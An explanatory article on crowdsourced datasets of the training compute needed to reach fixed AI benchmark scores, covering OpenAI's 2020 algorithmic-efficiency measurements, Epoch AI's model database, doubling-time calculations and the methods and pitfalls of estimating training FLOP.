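# Crowdsourced datasets of the compute needed to reach AI benchmark scores

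## What the datasets record and the question they answer

Several public datasets record how much computation it took to train or run an AI system that reached a given score on a standard test. Comparing these amounts by date shows how much the computation needed for the same score has fallen. OpenAI opened such a table to outside contributors in 2020. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a much larger database of AI models and their computation.

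Researchers use these tables to separate the effects of bigger computers and better methods on AI progress, since the two usually occur together. The distinction matters in practice because if the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, many other developers will soon be able to train what only the richest laboratories can train today, as Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

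### One entry, field by field

OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* is a file of twelve entries ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art"). One of them, without its web links, looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Metric | AlexNet |
| Publication date | 28 May 2019 |
| Publication | EfficientNet (b0) |
| Compute (teraflop/s-days) | 0.069 |
| Reduction factor | 44 |
| Analysis | EfficientNet |

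The publication is the system being measured. EfficientNet-b0 is the smallest in a family of image-recognition networks that Tan and Le designed at Google (*EfficientNet*, 2019).

The metric field holds the name of a different, older network, AlexNet, which set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Here the name stands for a score of 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed test with known answers on which anyone can score a system in the same way. The system has to name what each photograph in the test shows. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right label is among the system's five best guesses, while top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess. Every entry under the "AlexNet" metric must reach the same 79.1%, which is called the score threshold.

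EfficientNet-b0 can do much better than 79.1%. Tan and Le report 93.3% top-5 accuracy for the fully trained network. The entry covers only the part of the training run before the network passed the threshold, and ignores the rest. (The figure 79.1% also appears in Tan and Le's own results, but there it is the top-1 accuracy of a larger sibling, EfficientNet-B1. The match is a coincidence.)

The compute field is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, including assignments of such numbers as well as arithmetic, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains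 how its staff fill in missing figures, counts two.

FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A teraflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day (86,400 seconds) at a trillion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, just as a kilowatt-hour is the energy used in an hour at one kilowatt. EfficientNet-b0's 0.069 teraflop/s-days is therefore about 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP. The corresponding entry for AlexNet is 3.1 teraflop/s-days, or about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

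Both figures are training compute, the FLOP that go into adjusting a network's internal numbers until it performs well. The count normally covers only the final training run, so it excludes failed attempts and the automated search through possible designs that Tan and Le used to arrive at EfficientNet-b0. Inference compute is the FLOP that a trained network uses each time someone runs it on a task. Tan and Le put this at 0.39 billion per photograph for EfficientNet-b0, so training the network up to the threshold took about as much arithmetic as labelling 15 million photographs with it.

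The reduction factor is AlexNet's compute divided by EfficientNet-b0's. It is 45 using the rounded figures in the file and 44 using the less rounded ones in the paper the file is based on, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown obtained most of their figures by retraining published networks and counting the compute used until each network reached the threshold. For EfficientNet-b0, they relied on correspondence with its designers, but the analysis field cites only the EfficientNet paper.

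### Holding the score still

Algorithmic efficiency, the quantity that changed 44-fold, is how little compute a method needs to reach a score threshold, leaving out hardware improvements. Computer scientists have long judged methods for classic problems, such as sorting a list, by the number of steps they take to finish. Machine learning has no finished answer, because a network can always be a little more or less accurate, so Hernandez and Brown fix the accuracy and compare the compute needed to reach it.

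The alternative is to compare accuracies directly, but equal gains in score can represent very different improvements. Hernandez and Brown give the example of one system that goes from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy and another that goes from 89% to 94%. Both gain five percentage points, but the first cuts its errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by less than half. A 44-fold reduction in FLOP is easier to interpret and means the same thing for a translation system as for an image classifier, although it may be harder to achieve in one field than in the other.

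A later or more accurate network can need more compute to reach a given score. ResNet-50 is newer than GoogLeNet and more accurate when fully trained, but in Hernandez and Brown's tests it needed about 1.4 teraflop/s-days to reach the AlexNet threshold, while GoogLeNet needed 0.71. GoogLeNet therefore kept the efficiency record (the lowest compute to reach the threshold up to that date) until 2017, when MobileNet needed 0.28. The ranking depends on the threshold, and ResNet-50 would rank ahead of GoogLeNet if the threshold were higher than GoogLeNet can reach.

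### Three quantities that readers mistake for it

Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Over roughly the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. Developers used the efficiency gains, and much more compute, to build systems with abilities that no earlier system had. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run known to Epoch AI, which produced the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 80 billion times the figure in the EfficientNet-b0 entry.

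Effective compute combines rising budgets and falling requirements into a single number by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Hernandez and Brown multiply a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold increase between 2012 and 2018. They present this as the most speculative part of their paper, which is reasonable because it applies a gain measured on one image benchmark to very large runs that mostly had nothing to do with images.

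The FLOP a training run needs only partly determines its price, which also depends on what chips cost, what cloud companies charge and utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest, DAWNBench, in which entrants trained networks to 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as cheaply as they could. They cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown found no saving in FLOP close to that for the same threshold, even over four years. Epoch AI estimates that training costs for the largest models grow 3.5-fold a year while compute grows fivefold. Cheaper computation accounts for much of the difference.

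People also confuse falling compute with a rising best score. A leaderboard ranks systems by score, regardless of how much compute they used. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of an index that combines many benchmarks, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Readers can't tell from those scores which model needed less compute. A leaderboard would also rank the largest network in Tan and Le's paper, EfficientNet-B7, level with the best previous system, GPipe, because both reached 84.3% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Yet EfficientNet-B7 was 8.4 times smaller and ran 6.1 times faster.

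Compute to a fixed score also doesn't measure how hard an ability was to achieve in the first place, only how fast the compute it requires falls afterwards. AlexNet has a reduction factor of 1 in OpenAI's file because it sets the baseline, although reaching 79.1% in 2012 was itself a large advance. Hernandez and Brown think that such new abilities make up a bigger share of progress than the later reductions in compute do.

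### Doubling time

A factor of 44 means little without the period over which it accrued. The usual way to combine the two is a doubling time, the time in which algorithmic efficiency doubles and the compute needed for a threshold halves:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(reduction factor)

The number of doublings in a factor of 44 is its base-2 logarithm, 5.46, which lies between five doublings (a factor of 32) and six (a factor of 64). The file dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet-b0 to 28 May 2019, 83.8 months later. Dividing 83.8 by 5.46 gives 15.4 months per doubling. Hernandez and Brown publish a slightly slower figure of 16 months, but the difference is unimportant.

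Some authors prefer a yearly factor, which is 2^(12/T) for a doubling time of T months. A doubling time of 15.4 months gives a factor of 1.7, so each year reaching the threshold took a little under 60% of the previous year's compute. The same conversion works for quantities that grow. Epoch AI's figure of a fivefold yearly increase in the compute of leading language models corresponds to a doubling every 5.2 months.

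OpenAI compares its doubling time with those of other technologies, which were 10 months for the efficiency of DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density (Moore's law), and six years for solar energy. At the two-year pace, hardware would have improved about 11-fold between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so combining this with the 44-fold algorithmic gain, the hardware cost of training to AlexNet's level fell roughly 500-fold on these assumptions.

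The formula uses only the endpoints, so it can misleadingly suggest a steady pace. Between neighbouring records in OpenAI's file, the doubling time varies widely. It was under three months from MobileNet to ShuffleNet, both from 2017, and three to four years from ShuffleNet to its successor a year later. An average doubling time of 15 or 16 months fairly describes the full seven years, but with only six records, a single strong or weak entry at either end would have shifted it.

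### Who may contribute

"Crowdsourced" covers three degrees of openness, and they differ in what an outsider may do.

A dataset is crowdsourced in the most literal sense when anyone may submit an entry. OpenAI's file is an example. Contributors submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the files that the owner can accept or decline, along with the supporting calculation. But as of January 2025, OpenAI's repository had last changed on 1 June 2020, within two months of its creation.

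More often, a paid staff compiles the table and anyone may propose corrections. The main example is Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of AI systems going back to 1950. Epoch AI asks readers to report mistakes and missing models. By November 2026 the database listed 3,731 models, 1,429 of them with a training compute figure. Unlike OpenAI's file, it has no column for benchmark scores in its published field list, so an analyst has to get the scores elsewhere. Its compute column gives the total used to train a model, while OpenAI's gives the amount used up to the threshold.

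A model can reach a given benchmark score well before its training ends. The smaller version of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train in full, or about 38 teraflop/s-days. It matched an earlier translation system roughly a fifth of the way through, so OpenAI's file lists it at 8 teraflop/s-days. Using the full total instead would overstate the compute needed to match that system almost fivefold.

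Other datasets come from open competitions, in which anyone may try for a record under fixed rules. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan (2024) set up in *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The records are in minutes rather than FLOP. Because the hardware is fixed, time is a usable stand-in for compute, though entrants can also cut time by keeping the chips busier, without doing less arithmetic.

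## Compute to a fixed score: the OpenAI measurement of 2020

Papers on image classifiers report the accuracy of the finished network. Researchers have little reason to record when, during training, it became more accurate than an older one such as AlexNet, so Hernandez and Brown had to retrain most of the classifiers in OpenAI's file.

### Retraining fifteen networks

Hernandez and Brown took fifteen designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ShuffleNet v2 (2018). Most came as ready-made examples with PyTorch, a free programming library for neural networks. For MobileNet and ShuffleNet, they used code published by other programmers. They trained each network for 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, in batches of 256. After each batch, the program slightly adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They then looked for the first epoch at which each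 network did at least as well as their own copy of AlexNet.

The compute up to that point is a product:

training compute = epochs × images per epoch × operations per image × 3

A software tool counted the operations a network needs to label one image. Training compute is that count multiplied by the number of images, the number of epochs and three. The factor of three covers the labelling and the backward pass, which works out how each internal number should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the labelling. The formula printed in the paper omits the three, but the results include it. For AlexNet, 90 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.77 billion operations × 3 comes to 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 3.1 teraflop/s-days. EfficientNet-b0, the sixteenth network, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image, or 0.069 teraflop/s-days.

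Six of the sixteen held the efficiency record at some point:

| Network | Published | Teraflop/s-days | Epochs needed | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
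| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The last column of gains is the product of the two middle ones, which show that the record holders reduced compute in quite different ways. An epoch of GoogLeNet takes 2.6 times as much compute as an epoch of AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needs only 8 epochs. ShuffleNet needs three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet but uses about a fourteenth of the arithmetic per image. EfficientNet-b0 uses more compute per image than ShuffleNet but needs very few epochs.

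Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the fixed score, with VGG-11 taking about 4.3 teraflop/s-days and Wide ResNet-50 about 3.6. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet, but Hernandez and Brown's plot of accuracy against FLOP shows that it took more compute to reach every level of accuracy that both attain. GoogLeNet took less than AlexNet at every level. For pairs like these, the choice of threshold doesn't change which network needs less compute, but it can change the size of the gap.

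### Which ideas saved the compute

Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to five ideas: batch normalization (rescaling the values that pass between layers, which keeps training stable), residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers), sparsity (leaving out many connections between layers), automated search for good designs, and choosing the right network size for the target score. They ran few ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time) and relied mainly on what the networks' designers had reported. They note that designers have a reason to emphasize what was new in their own work.

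The savings claimed for individual inventions don't multiply to the measured total either. The inventors of batch normalization reported a 14-fold saving on another network, and GoogLeNet, whose designers stressed sparsity, beat AlexNet by a factor of 4.3. Those two numbers alone multiply to 60, more than the whole measured gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same when they retrained language models with improvements removed singly and together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. So the total in OpenAI's table is better established than any division of it among inventions.

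### How much rests on small choices

The learning rate sets how much the program changes a network's internal numbers at each step. Training normally starts with large steps and shrinks them later, and accuracy tends to jump when they shrink. Hernandez and Brown first used a schedule that cut the rate tenfold after 30 epochs. Many of the networks then matched AlexNet at epoch 31, so the measured efficiency depended on the timing of the cut as much as on the quality of the design. They replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

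A change of that size can substantially change the record series, because each entry measures a design together with its training recipe. If GoogLeNet had needed 31 epochs instead of 8, its gain over AlexNet would have been a factor of 1.1 instead of 4.3, and the series would have shown almost no progress for 2014. With 31 epochs, ShuffleNet v2's gain would have been a factor of 16 instead of 25. The smooth schedule is still the better choice, since someone who only wanted AlexNet's accuracy would be unlikely to wait 30 epochs for a drop in the learning rate.

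The figure of 44 avoids this problem because the count for EfficientNet-b0 came from its designers, but it has a similar one. The designers trained the network with one epoch of warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from a low value, instead of their usual five. With five, the network would still have been warming up at epoch 4 and would probably have passed the threshold later. Counting in whole epochs also makes the figure less precise. The gain would have been 59 if EfficientNet-b0 had needed three epochs, and 36 if it had needed five.

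At the other end of the series, AlexNet's 90 epochs matter just as much. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if its designers had stopped at 62. They mention this in a footnote and see no simple way to correct for it. Any table of this kind has the same problem, because the first system to reach a score sets both the threshold and the baseline, and its designers may have trained it for much longer than they needed to.

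Doubling times are less sensitive to error than the gains they are calculated from, because they depend on the logarithm of the gain. Cutting the gain from 44 to 30 lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to 17. An error as large as the effect of the learning-rate schedule would still matter. If EfficientNet-b0 really needed four times the listed compute, the gain would be 11 and the doubling time 24 months, which is the pace of Moore's law. The data comfortably support a doubling time between one and two years, but the figure of 16 months holds only for this exact set of choices.

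The compute needed also depends on the network's size. AlexNet was about the right size for its own score, while most later networks were built for higher scores. When Hernandez and Brown reduced ResNet-50's depth, width and image resolution, it reached AlexNet's score with 2.1 times less compute. That would put it at about 0.65 teraflop/s-days, just below GoogLeNet's 0.71, so the smaller ResNet would have set a record for least compute, which the standard version did not.

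Several of the remaining biases make progress look too small. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original, and hardly anyone had tuned the newer networks for early learning, apart from the smoother schedule. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez treated the lack of tuning as an advantage, because a number that nobody has tried to improve is harder to distort. OpenAI's call for public submissions weakened that advantage by giving contributors a reason to tune for the threshold.

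### Other scores and other tasks

One benchmark and one score are a narrow basis for a claim about AI, so Hernandez and Brown collected whatever other comparisons they could:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in compute | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 92.9% top-5 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer (base) | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
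| English–French translation, higher score | GNMT | Transformer (big) | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown included the ResNet-50 row because they worried that the rate of progress would depend heavily on the score chosen as the threshold. They were surprised to find an efficiency doubling time of 17 months at this higher score, compared with 16 months at AlexNet's. They call this a shallow investigation. The row compares only two systems, and the compute amounts listed with it in OpenAI's file don't give a factor of 10.

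None of the other rows involved retraining. For translation, Hernandez and Brown took published estimates of total compute and asked the Transformer's designers how far into training it had matched the older systems. Seq2Seq had used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, 61 times as much as the smaller Transformer needed to match it. For Go, they combined a 4.4-fold drop in estimated total compute with the fact that AlphaZero matched its predecessor after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

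OpenAI Five beat the world champions of Dota 2, a video game for two teams, in April 2019 after ten months of training. During that time the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, and the system's developers kept adapting the partly trained network to the new conditions, a procedure they called surgery. Afterwards they trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the project's own report, gives 770,000 teraflop/s-days for OpenAI Five up to the match and 150,000 for Rerun. The developers advise taking the first figure "with a large grain of salt" because of the surgery. Both figures cover only the work of adjusting the network, which leaves out most of the compute used.

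Some of that fivefold saving came from better methods, and some came from training on a task that no longer changed. Hernandez and Brown say they can't separate the two. They also warn that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and come mostly from single research groups, whereas the rates for images and translation reflect the work of a whole research community. A group that has just built something for the first time usually knows how to do it with less compute the second time. That saving can happen once, in a few weeks, so it makes no sense to extrapolate it as a 25-day doubling time.

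They also draw a weaker conclusion from these rows, which holds up better. After its first eightfold gain, Go would need only a further threefold gain over the next five years to overtake the pace of image recognition, and Dota 2 would need a further fivefold gain. If those modest gains arrived, the image recognition figure would be on the slow side. Translation is better evidence for this, with a 61-fold gain over three years and systems from more than one group.

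### Progress before the first entry

Hernandez and Brown think their method understates progress mainly because it leaves out the advances that first made a score reachable. Measuring AlexNet's own contribution would require estimating how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 79.1% accuracy. In Go, they suggest, DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to reach AlphaGo's level. Any working system is an astronomical improvement over brute-force search through every possibility. Hernandez told Koehler that a new ability might reduce the compute needed for a task by a factor of a hundred or a thousand at once, and that the measured gain was "more like a floor".

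Comparing against brute force shows an enormous gain for every ability, whether the field advanced quickly over the past decade or not at all, so the comparison can't show how much progress the field made in that time. Hernandez and Brown concede that such a number might mean little and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. Their DQN figure is a guess about an experiment they didn't run.

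Gundlach and colleagues have since run a similar experiment on a small scale. They trained LSTMs, the standard language-model design before the Transformer, at a range of sizes and compared them with modern Transformers. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy score and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap grows with the target score, as the argument about new abilities requires. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 in compute to the switch from LSTMs to an early style of Transformer. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they allow that better settings might narrow the gap.

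The main evidence for images comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attribute part of the difference from OpenAI's 16 months to AlexNet's low accuracy threshold, because older networks can soon reach an easy score with more compute alone but may not reach a hard one with any realistic amount. In their model, the halving time ranges from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%, so the choice of threshold can change the estimate about tenfold.

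Their numbers don't support that explanation of the gap very well. Their model gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, half of what retraining gave at AlexNet's level, which is about 63% on the same scale. Most of the gap must therefore come from the difference in method. The halving time falls only from 7.7 months to 6.7 between 60% and 80%, which fits the small difference that Hernandez and Brown saw between AlexNet's level and ResNet-50's. The sharp drop comes at 88%, slightly above what the best networks trained without extra data had achieved, where the model extrapolates the performance of older designs far outside the range anyone had tried.

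There is also a bias in the opposite direction. The first system to reach a score often uses more compute than it needs, because its designers were only trying to reach the score, and removing the waste later counts as algorithmic progress. AlexNet's last 28 epochs and the ten months of patches to OpenAI Five both inflate the later gains this way.

"Floor" seems fair for image classification, provided the floor is nearer 30 than 44. It is much less secure for AI as a whole, because every task in the comparison had attracted heavy investment and was already known for rapid progress. Hernandez and Brown also say that the same techniques might reduce compute only slightly on certain reasoning tasks.

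### Why retrained entries are better, and rare

Figures from different papers often come from different tests. The AlexNet paper reports 83.0% top-5 accuracy, four points above the threshold named after the network. SqueezeNet's paper reports 80.3%, which would place it below AlexNet in a table compiled from the two papers. When Hernandez and Brown trained both networks and tested them the same way, on a single central crop of each photograph, SqueezeNet scored 80.6% and AlexNet 79.0%. The difference between the published and retested figures is larger for VGG-11, which scored 93.0% in its paper and 86.8% in their test. Retraining also keeps the training images the same across networks and produces the full learning curve, which is needed to tell when a network crossed the threshold.

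Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, exclude retrained versions from their data. They consider the reported accuracy of such versions unreliable, and they have some grounds for this, since the copy of ShuffleNet that Hernandez and Brown trained fell three points short of the accuracy in the ShuffleNet paper. They also object that an old network run with new software benefits from faster libraries, which hides part of the progress. This is a significant problem for estimates based on running time, but it matters less here because a faster library doesn't change the number of operations. A more serious objection is that retraining at a low score tests designs outside the conditions they were made for. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 digit-reading network. A miniature version of a modern Transformer, given the same small amount of compute, performed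 poorly. But when Karpathy kept the old network's size and modernized its training, the error rate fell by 60%, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

Progress is easier to measure in fields with older software. For mixed-integer programming, a type of planning problem, Robert Bixby compared 21 years of commercial solvers on 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed, and Hernandez and Brown calculate from his results that speed doubled every 13 months. Old solvers still run as they did when they were sold, but researchers have to retrain an old neural network and choose its settings.

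That takes judgement as well as computing time, because a badly tuned old method makes the new one look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with an older optimizer (the method that adjusts the model's weights) once batches exceeded 128 examples. Researchers had long thought this optimizer inferior, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Searching for such settings at every model size soon takes too much computing time.

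Training runs have also become too large for this kind of experiment. Training all fifteen networks in the 2020 experiment for the full 90 epochs takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP by the same method of counting. The run that produced Grok 4 used about 36 million times as much. This helps explain why every estimate of the pace of pre-training progress in language models that Epoch AI compares in its survey uses observational data, meaning results from models that others had already trained for their own purposes.

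The original developers could provide comparable entries with very little effort, as the designers of EfficientNet and the Transformer did. This is because every training run produces a learning curve, and the compute needed to reach a given score can be read from that curve.

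## Counting training compute, and errors in the entries

A learning curve plots accuracy against training steps, so converting steps to compute requires working out how much arithmetic each step takes. Programs called profilers try to count a network's operations as it runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* tested several and found that they could count the operations used to label an example but not those in a whole training run.

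Researchers therefore estimate the total in one of two ways, which Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, call network operations and hardware burden:

network operations = epochs × network passes per epoch × FLOP per pass

hardware burden = processors × speed of each × running time

The first formula requires the network's design and the amount of training data, while the second requires only the type and number of chips and how long they ran. Thompson and colleagues apply each formula separately to pre-training, main training and fine-tuning (later training on a narrower task) and add up the results.

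### Six FLOP per parameter per token

For most language models, network operations come down to one rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token: one to multiply an incoming value by the parameter and one to add the product to a running sum.

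For each layer, the backward pass computes how the layer's parameters affected the error and how its input did. The second result is used in the same calculation for the layer before it. Each result takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token to the forward pass's 2, for a total of 6. Updating the parameters also takes compute, but this happens once per batch rather than once per token, so it is negligible when batches are large. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the rule in this form.

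Meta trained its language model Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding more chips would have shortened the training run without changing this number.

The rule is approximate, and the size of the error depends on the model. It slightly overstates the compute in the backward pass, because the first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients to. *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks* reports measurements in which the first layer's backward pass took as much arithmetic as its forward pass, while the other layers' backward passes took twice as much as their forward passes.

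A bigger omission is attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others in the text. These comparisons require arithmetic but no parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, leaves them out because they typically take up less than 10% of the compute in the models it covers. By the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), they increase each layer's compute by a fraction s/(6h), where s is the length of the text in tokens and h is the layer's width. With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, the increase is 3%. With texts of 128,000 tokens it would be about 170%, so the rule would miss more than half of the compute.

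The estimate also depends on which parameters the rule counts. A language model starts with a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Another table at the end turns numbers back into tokens, which does take arithmetic. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the two tables hold between 15% and 67% of all parameters, so leaving out both can cut the estimate to a third. In the largest models, the tables hold a small share of the parameters and the choice hardly matters.

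Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters, each token passes through only half of them, so the GPT-3 paper counts 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the rule's 6. For a trillion tokens, this gives 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models need the same kind of correction because they send each token through only a few of many parallel sections.

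Image networks, by contrast, perform many operations per parameter because they apply the same small filter at many positions in a photograph. EfficientNet-b0 has 5.3 million parameters, and Tan and Le report that it performs 0.39 billion operations per photograph, or about 74 per parameter. For these networks, Epoch AI counts connections instead of parameters.

It is easy to miscount the operations in a convolutional layer. Suppose a layer applies D filters, each K × K, to an image of height H and width W with C channels, moving S positions at a time. The correct count is 2 × K² × C × H × W × D / S², which Epoch AI gives in a table. But the worked example below the table uses 2 × H² × W² × C × D / S², and Epoch AI's current documentation gives this second formula as the rule. For the 400 × 400 images and 5 × 5 filters in the example, the wrong formula gives 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP, 6,400 times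 the correct 1.6 × 10^8. It isn't clear whether anyone used the wrong formula for a real entry. Staff take the operations per image directly from a paper when it reports them, which probably limited any errors.

### From chip-days to FLOP

The second method suits systems whose designers say little about the design but mention the hardware. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, a network that OpenAI built in 2020 to complete pictures. OpenAI said that its largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumes that the training run achieved 30% of it:

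2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI reported only the first of these numbers and the type of chip. The speed of 125 trillion assumes 16-bit numbers, which Epoch AI considers likely for a large company in 2020. With 32-bit numbers, the V100's peak is about 16 trillion, and the estimate would fall to about an eighth of its value. The 30% is also an assumption. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs, and 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

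Thompson and colleagues leave utilization out of their formula, so their hardware burden measures the computation the chips could have done at full utilization. For ImageGPT it would be 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times Epoch AI's figure. A dataset that mixes the two definitions would make some systems appear to have used about three times as much compute as others that actually used the same amount.

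Utilization has two definitions as well. To save memory, some systems discard intermediate results during the forward pass and repeat the pass later. The chips then do 4 units of arithmetic for every 3 the model needs, and the Megatron-LM paper counts all 4. Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the database's fields, lists one column for utilization based on the arithmetic the model needs and another for utilization based on everything the chips do. Using the second figure in the formula for a system like Megatron-LM would overstate training compute by a third.

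Llama 2-70B is documented well enough to try both methods. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of A100 time. At a peak of 312 trillion operations per second and an assumed 40% utilization, this comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 8% less than the 8.4 × 10^23 from the rule of six.

The database also gives a utilization of 0.4191975017 for this model. Dividing 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the peak capacity of the chips gives the same ten digits. The compute field in the documentation contains "8.1e+0", evidently the same 8.1 with the exponent cut off. The utilization was therefore almost certainly calculated from the compute estimate and can't be used to check it. Only 63 models have a utilization entry, compared with 1,429 that have a training compute figure, so most hardware-based estimates must rest on an assumed utilization. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

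### How well the two methods agree

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that made both methods popular, gives both results for several systems:

| System | Network operations (10^15 FLOP) | From chips and time (10^15 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 470 | 500 |
| VGG | 8,524 | 10,000 |
| Seq2Seq | 7,300 | 8,100 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 26,000 | 21,000 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1,900,000 | 2,800,000 |

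The two methods differ by at most a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI found gaps of at most 1.7 in a similar comparison. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. The Seq2Seq estimates agree less closely than the row shows, because the numbers OpenAI multiplies to get 7,300 actually give about 11,100. With the corrected figure, the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4, still within the range of the other rows.

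Whether an estimate from chip time agrees with a count of operations depends on choosing a sensible utilization. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer and estimated that training the larger version took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The estimate multiplies 3.5 days by eight Nvidia P100 chips at 9.5 trillion operations per second each. The paper calls this a sustained speed, but it is close to the chip's peak. OpenAI's 2018 analysis puts the Transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, a third as much. Epoch AI gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP by counting operations.

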